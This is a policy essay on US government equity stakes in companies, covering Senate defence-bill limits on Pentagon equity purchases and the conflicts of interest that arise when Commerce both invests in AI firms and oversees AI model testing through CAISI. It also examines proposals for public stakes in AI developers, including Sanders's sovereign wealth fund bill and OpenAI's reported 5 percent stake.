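The Pentagon created its Office of Strategic Capital in December 2022 to draw private money into military technology. The office mainly makes and guarantees loans. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital* lists the power to buy equity as a question for Congress. *Congress rejected Pentagon office’s equity power* (Mueller, 2026) cites a person familiar with the process, who said Congress had already declined to pass proposals to grant this power, signalling that the office lacked it. Yet the Pentagon took warrants in the magnet maker Vulcan Elements alongside one of the office's loans.

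The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the defence bill that the Armed Services Committee sent to the full Senate in June 2026, would let the office buy equity, but only in critical minerals, materials and chemicals, and in batteries. The office could not take board seats or "any other form of voting representation". It would have to certify that the investment served national security and was the most cost-effective option, and that the company either could not get adequate commercial credit or could not expand in time without the money.

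The $500 million cap would rule out a repeat of the Pentagon's $1 billion investment in L3Harris's missile business, and rocket motors probably fall outside the permitted industries anyway. The 40 percent cap is less clear, because the total may or may not include the Pentagon's own money. If private investors have put $300 million into a company, the office can add up to $200 million when its own money counts toward the total (40 percent of $500 million), but only $120 million when it doesn't.

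Congress would learn far more than it does now. The office would have to brief the defence committees within five days of signing a term sheet, then wait 15 business days before making a binding agreement, or 30 for investments of $50 million or more. It would give them the full term sheet, the legal authority, the expected cost and "clear criteria" for exiting the investment. The Pentagon would also have to send the committees the term sheets for its past deals. Congress would then have a record of the Pentagon's stakes, though not of Commerce's. The public might see little of it because the notices could be classified.

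The bill's conflict-of-interest review covers individuals but not the state's own conflict as an owner, customer and regulator. Before spending any money, the office must identify everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company and look for conflicts between its leaders and federal officials, which could catch an official whose former business partner runs a mine. Even for personal conflicts, the bill has a gap, because the committee reportedly rejected an amendment that would have banned stakes in firms with ties to the president, his family or his cabinet. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said Republican colleagues had worried about offending the president, according to Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies*.

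Two details could weaken the bill further. First, it makes the new account the only route to equity under title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the military, but the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act, which is in title 50, for its MP Materials investment and could perhaps use it again. Second, the office's "authorities" under the new subsection end on 31 December 2037, and the same subsection contains the rule that lets the office dispose of its shares. Read literally, the sunset might end the office's clearest power to sell shares as well as its power to buy them. Even on a more generous reading, the office could buy shares on 30 December 2037 and keep them indefinitely.

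The committee may not want a quick exit. A staff member quoted in Defense One's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* called the effort to reduce China's dominance of these industries "a decade-plus long project". That is a fair reason to give the programme eleven years, but a weaker one for leaving out an end date for each stake, because a company that succeeds in its fourth year no longer needs a state shareholder in its tenth.

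### What can still pass

All three proposals lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both houses pass them first. Neither the INVEST Act nor Davidson's bill appears to have passed either house. The Senate's equity terms have the best chance because they are part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version that the House had passed with the Senate committee's, and in early December Congress had yet to finish the final bill. Free-market groups were still warning against the equity provision on 13 November (Bolt, 2026, *Free-Market Conservatives Are Sounding the Alarm on a Little-Noticed Defense Bill Provision*).

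Even if the provision survives, the account may have no money at first. The Senate bill would authorise $250 million for the 2027 financial year, but the committees that control spending would still have to provide it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026). Defense One quotes a House spending bill that funds the office's loans, guarantees and technical assistance without mentioning equity.

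### Husted's case and Cato's reply

Sen. Jon Husted supports the government's stakes but wants them to end. In *Husted leads push to protect taxpayer investments and reduce national debt*, published by his office, he praises the administration's investments in chips and minerals but points out that no law requires the government to sell them once they have served their purpose. He warns that future administrations could use the stakes to influence companies and "advance political agendas".

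His worry is realistic. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reported in October that progressives looking ahead to the 2028 election were already considering how to use the stakes for their own goals. But the bill would not prevent this, because its deadline is June 2034. The president who takes office in January 2029 could keep every existing stake for a full four-year term and leave the sale to a successor. To guard against the next administration, the bill would have to set a deadline before January 2029 or require the government to give up its votes and vetoes by then.

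Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute thinks the whole approach is a mistake. In *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio*, DeHaven (2026) concedes that the Senate's limits are better than none but argues that such rules "make a dangerous policy more permanent". An improvised purchase can be challenged in court and in the next election, whereas a statutory account has staff, a budget and a legal basis. DeHaven would rather use purchase contracts, grants and faster permits, which can support a mine without giving the government a continuing interest in its share price.

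The argument is strong against the House and Senate bills, because both create a new power to buy. The case of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac partly supports it, since the 2008 law gave the Treasury a clear legal basis for its stake, which it still holds. The argument is weaker against the INVEST Act, which authorises no purchases. DeHaven could still object that a deadline for future stakes implies that Congress expects agencies to keep buying. Government lawyers might cite that wording in cases such as the one over Intel, where the government's power to take shares is in dispute. A sentence stating that the bill grants no such power would fix this.

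Cato's position is weak because the purchases have continued without rules. DeHaven counted more than 20 companies in June 2026, and Cato's tally reached 40 in October, although Congress had passed none of these bills. Congress could ban new stakes, which would suit DeHaven, but Henagan thinks the debate over whether the government should hold them "appears to be settled", with support on the left, the populist right and in the centre. The protests against the defence bill suggest that Henagan is a little too confident. But a ban would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and it would leave existing stakes in place unless it also set a date for selling them.

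## AI oversight and public stakes in AI companies

The US Commerce Department owns shares in Intel and decides which advanced chips American companies may export. It also runs the government's main centre for testing new AI models, and in June 2026 it agreed to take shares in an AI company. The government does not appear to own part of any leading AI developer yet, but it has discussed the idea with OpenAI, and a Senate bill would give the public a 50% stake in every large AI company.

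### The chain of command at Commerce

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is in charge of the officials who buy shares in technology companies and of those who test or restrict the companies' products:

- President Donald Trump
  - Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department holds the Intel shares
    - Bureau of Industry and Security, under Jeffrey Kessler, which licenses chip exports
    - National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under Arvind Raman
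      - Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, with Raman as acting director
      - CHIPS Research and Development Office, which arranged the stake in the AI company SandboxAQ

The testers and one group of investors therefore work in the same institute. Raman has been acting head of CAISI since its director resigned in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). Lutnick probably has more say over the investments than Raman does, but he directs the testers too. Under his direction, CAISI took on a friendlier role than an inspector's, becoming the AI industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

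The Intel shares also give Commerce an indirect interest in how fast AI developers grow. Intel sells more chips when developers build more data centres, so a safety rule that slowed the whole industry would probably lower the value of the state's shares. The effect of any single ruling would be small, and there is no public evidence that the shares have influenced a CAISI test.

### The stake in SandboxAQ

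On 17 June 2026 the Commerce Department signed an agreement to give SandboxAQ $500 million under the CHIPS and Science Act. The company uses AI to search for new materials. It will look for magnets that need no rare earths, better catalysts and batteries, and replacements for the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, all for use in chip making.

In return, Commerce will receive a "minority, non-controlling equity stake", according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ*. The department did not announce the size of the stake, whether the shares carry voting rights, or when it would sell them. Its October research awards did specify non-voting shares.

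The conflict of interest is mostly potential. SandboxAQ is not among CAISI's known testing partners, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, all makers of general-purpose models. But software that screens millions of molecules for useful properties could in principle also find dangerous ones, so CAISI might later have good reason to examine it. A bad report would then reduce the value of shares that another office in the same institute had negotiated.

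### What CAISI can and cannot do

CAISI tests models with developers' permission. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet public. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can find out what the models can do.

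Officials who evaluate unreleased models for CAISI may learn that one is unusually good or unusually dangerous, and can then guess what will happen to the developer's value. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, so this knowledge can spread beyond CAISI. If the government owned shares in a developer, it would need a firewall between anyone with this knowledge and whoever decided when to sell.

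CAISI cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the news site Transformer, points out that neither the developers nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to listen to it. Congress has not written CAISI's duties into law either, so a commerce secretary can change them.

A body with no legal powers depends heavily on publishing its findings, because ministers find a public warning harder to ignore than a private one. In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described this as a pause while officials carried out a new executive order. CAISI had still not resumed publishing in early November, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center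 for AI safety* (2026).

The same investigation found that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention, and both could be right. The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This is in line with an order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), to use the term "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch.

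### The rules for reviewing a new model

No federal law required a developer to submit a model for testing before release as of December 2026. The main rules come from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary review:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
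2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work and only consult Commerce, which acts through NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangers if developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short.

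The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which buys AI systems and owns stakes in several of its suppliers. So even if Commerce sold all its shares, the review would still involve a department that invests in technology companies.

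Outsiders cannot check how the review works in practice. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that it was still secret on 13 October and calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That description is fair if developers think refusing a voluntary review would provoke something worse.

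More rules may follow. In September Trump asked the leading developers to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but he did not explain how his administration would monitor it. In October he put Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Its report is due around the start of February 2027.

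### Anthropic's models go offline

The government's strongest power over AI models so far has come from export law. In June 2026 Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because it was worried that they could carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the controls led Anthropic to take the models offline entirely. According to the White House, Mythos had earlier reached a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Commerce lifted the controls after about two weeks.

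CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision. Transformer's account describes a struggle between people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks, in which Lutnick apparently mattered less. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) instead puts Lutnick "at the center of the showdown", but it doesn't give the testers the deciding role either.

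The government owned no part of Anthropic, so its interests as a shareholder cannot explain the controls or their removal. But if it had owned 5 percent of OpenAI, it would have gained from every customer who switched to OpenAI while Anthropic's models were offline. Anthropic would then have had good reason to distrust the decision, even if the officials who made it had considered only the risk from hackers.

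### How CAISI lost two directors

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI. Burns gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, which ended his personal financial conflict of interest. The White House had him removed after four days, and Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason.

According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce Department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction while he was still going through the hiring process. The department appointed Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, who resigned in July after about three months.

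Burns's work at Anthropic was publicly known when the administration chose him, though a government could reasonably have hesitated to appoint him, since a former employee may stay loyal to a company after giving up the shares. Ethics rules made him give up a stake that might have biased him, but nothing then protected him from his superiors. CAISI's director lacks a fixed term, one of the formal protections in Edwards and Waverman's study of telephone regulators. A future director testing the products of a developer partly owned by the government would know how quickly Burns had lost the job.

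### The British comparison

Britain has also put AI testing and AI investment under one minister. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has housed both the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies with up to £500 million of public money.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to block a release | None | None |
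| Money | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a temporary loan | Roughly six to eight times as much |
| Staff | Small | More than three times as many |
| Investors in the same department | Yes | Yes |
| Links to the top of government | Staff asked to report informally to the White House | Chief technology officer also advises the prime minister |

AISI seems to have had more effect on developers than CAISI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published notes on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. The secrecy around CAISI's results may partly explain the difference.

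The British arrangement creates a similar conflict of interest, but a milder one, because the state mostly invests in and tests different companies. The Sovereign AI Unit backs British firms, while AISI's best-known tests are of American models. However, British ministers also seek investment from the American developers, so they may not welcome a damning report about one of them. The financial conflict would be much greater if the unit bought a stake in a British company that built a leading model.

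A foreign tester can also be a useful check on a government that owns part of a developer, because the tester gains nothing from that government's shares. Conner asks whether the secret American framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to the models that most need independent testing.

### Proposals to strengthen or move CAISI

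The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June 2026, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors of AI models. Developers would need an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Congress does not appear to have passed either.

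Some lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI out of Commerce, whose main mission is economic growth, to the Energy, Defense or State department. Energy and Defense would bring technical expertise, but both have taken stakes in companies since January 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' table of government bodies that have taken stakes does not include State, but it does include the Development Finance Corporation, whose board the secretary of state chairs. It would be hard to find a large department with relevant expertise and no connection to the government's investments.

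### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan for public ownership, a bill titled the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Like the other bills, it lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

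Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that the public should own part of what AI developers have built because they trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge. He also wants the public to have control over AI, saying in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down".

The bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis from a free-market think tank, the companies would have to pay with newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 and hand them to the government:

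100 ÷ 200 = 50 percent

The existing owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work within 90 days.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares and vote them. According to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, it would have seven members: a chair, a vice chair, and one member each for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

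The summary values the fund at $7 trillion and has it pay out 5 percent a year. With about 340 million Americans, that comes to:

0.05 × $7 trillion ÷ 340 million = about $1,030 each

Sanders says companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but it would still have a lot to lose. In the earlier example, the safety order cost the government $2 billion. If it held half the shares, it would lose $10 billion, and an official who wrongly counted that loss separately would issue the order only if it prevented more than $30 billion of harm.

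A rule that lowered the value of the whole industry by 4 percent would cost the fund $280 billion and reduce each American's yearly payment by about $41. Alaska pays residents from a fund built on oil money, and the size of the yearly payment has been a major political issue there for years. Voters who received a similar payment from AI companies might punish a government that regulated those companies. But a fund that owned half of every large company would have little financial reason to favour one over another.

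The bill's summary sets no date for selling the state's stake. American Action Forum reads the text as fixing the stake permanently at 50 percent, because the tax would also apply to shares that companies issued later. The payout could still lead to an unplanned exit, since many technology companies pay small dividends or none and the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5 percent of its shares every year and received no new ones, its holding would halve in about 14 years.

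### Five percent of OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a much smaller stake. Under his proposal, which Quartz reports he first took to the administration in 2025, AI companies would donate shares to a public fund that paid returns directly to citizens. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported on 2 July that OpenAI and the administration were in early talks. There is no published contract, and the reports do not specify who would hold the shares or whether they would carry votes.

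At a valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth:

0.05 × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

Suppose testers find a problem and OpenAI delays a major release, and the delay lets a competitor take the lead and cuts OpenAI's value by 10 percent. The fund then loses:

0.10 × $42.6 billion = about $4.3 billion

A $4.3 billion loss is about $12.50 for each American. Few people would notice that amount, but a headline about the total would worry a minister who had presented the fund as a success. The benefits to the public would also be small. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value a year, the OpenAI shares would provide about $6 a person annually. A fund that received similar gifts from several developers would pay more, but still far less than the $1,000 that each Alaskan received in 2025.

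Alaska's fund also spreads its money over many kinds of investment, so its payments do not depend on how the state regulates a few companies. Norway's fund, which the Hoover Institution values at roughly $2 trillion, goes further by investing only abroad, where Norwegian regulators rarely have authority. A fund that held only American AI companies would have neither protection.

Altman has argued that a financial stake is the best way to share AI's gains with the public. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may also be seeking insurance against regulation. The price of that insurance could be reasonable. If OpenAI's owners feared a rule that would halve the company's value, giving away 5 percent would roughly pay for itself if it made the rule ten percentage points less likely:

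0.10 × 50 percent = 5 percent

This doesn't show that OpenAI has such a motive, but even a sincere gift could weaken oversight, because it would give the government the same financial interest.

The personal newsletter scenarica reports in *The Shareholder's Brake* that the White House asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6 days before news of the proposed stake. The model had crossed the company's high-risk threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI first gave it to about twenty vetted partners. The government was willing to ask for a slower release when it owned none of OpenAI, but nobody can know whether it would do so as readily if it held $42.6 billion of shares.

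### Trump's remarks and the missing terms

Trump has spoken warmly about public stakes in AI companies. In June 2026 he told reporters they would be "almost" a "partnership with the American public", according to ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*. He said he planned to meet AI executives to discuss the idea. In these remarks he proposed no limit on the government's votes or profits and no date for selling the stakes.

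*Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, November 2026) examines which forms of ownership would redistribute AI's economic gains and which would strengthen public oversight. Economic rights are needed for redistribution and voting rights for oversight. The Sanders bill tries to do both, and OpenAI's idea would mainly redistribute gains.

The table compares these two proposals with the stake that Commerce has already agreed to take:

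| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's idea | SandboxAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill | Press reports of early talks | Signed agreement |
| Votes | Half of all votes, plus board representatives | Not reported | Non-controlling; voting rights not announced |
| Money | $10 billion lost in the safety-order example | $4.3 billion lost if OpenAI's value falls 10 percent | Size of stake not announced |
| Information | Representatives would hear company plans in the boardroom | Not reported | Testers and investors share an institute |
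| Shared superior | President nominates the commissioners and appoints many regulators | President, if a federal body holds the shares | Raman, Lutnick and the president |
| Timing of sales | No planned sale, but a lower share price reduces the yearly payout | Not reported | Not announced |
| Exit terms | None | None reported | None announced |

A government that never sells its shares has no reason to delay a ruling until after a sale. But the Sanders fund would base its annual payout on its market value, so the government would have a similar reason to delay a ruling until after each year's valuation. In the example of an industry-wide rule, publishing the rule just after the valuation instead of just before it would add $14 billion to that year's payments.

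The bill would also place the fund in the Treasury, one of the departments that Executive Order 14409 puts in charge of reviewing new models. The independent commission would manage the shares, but the Treasury would both receive the payout and help review the models.

### Can public votes replace a regulator?

Supporters of public ownership would say that much of this worry is misplaced, because the votes are themselves a form of oversight. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes and complains that critics overlook their "civic dividends". The Sanders bill is the best test of this view, because it gives the public enough votes to influence company decisions and does not require the people who cast them to maximise profit.

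With half of the votes, the commission could defeat any proposal that needed a majority of shareholder votes. It could usually also pass its own proposals, since some other shareholders would not vote. But shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a product, so the commission's representatives on company boards would matter more. American Action Forum reports that these representatives would have to pursue the commission's goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company", and that other shareholders could not sue them for it.

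These board representatives could ask about a model that a developer used only internally, whereas CAISI can do so only if the developer agrees.

A developer that pauses for safety risks losing customers to one that does not, and a veto at a single company cannot solve this problem. A commission with representatives at every large developer could ask them all to pause together. The bill may prevent this, because it forbids the commission to use its rights to coordinate how the companies compete. The ban has a good reason, since an owner of half of every competitor could easily turn them into a cartel. Congress would have to make an exception for safety if it wanted the commission to coordinate a pause.

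There are stronger reasons to doubt that votes can replace a regulator. The commission has one seat for AI safety and one for public safety, so the other five members could outvote those two members. The summary also does not rank the five goals, so the commissioners could approve a risky model that would protect jobs at a struggling developer and still claim to be promoting worker welfare and financial solvency.

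The commission's votes would also depend on who controls the appointments, and a later president might fill it with people who wanted to speed up AI. The list from Congress would give some protection, but less than Canada's national pension fund has. According to the Hoover Institution, that fund's board chooses the managers, and changing the governing law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces.

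The American Action Forum, which opposes public stakes in general, argues in *AI Brought to You by the Feds* that companies could also use government directors to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. An established developer, for example, might welcome expensive safety tests that a small one could not afford. The commission would have a duty to promote fair competition, but its fund would own half of the established company and possibly none of the small one.

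An oversight body has to test a model, apply the same rule to every developer and explain its decision so that a court can check it. The bill's summary does not give the commission a laboratory or require it to publish reasons for its votes. The commission would probably need CAISI's test results, and it would have no say over companies below the sales threshold or foreign developers without American businesses.

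Oversight would be hardest after a mistake. Suppose the commission's representatives approve a release and criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital network. The regulator investigating it would have to criticise a decision made by other federal appointees, at a company in which the government owned half the shares. The representatives' votes might prevent some bad releases, but they would make an independent regulator more necessary, because the state would share the blame for the releases it had approved.
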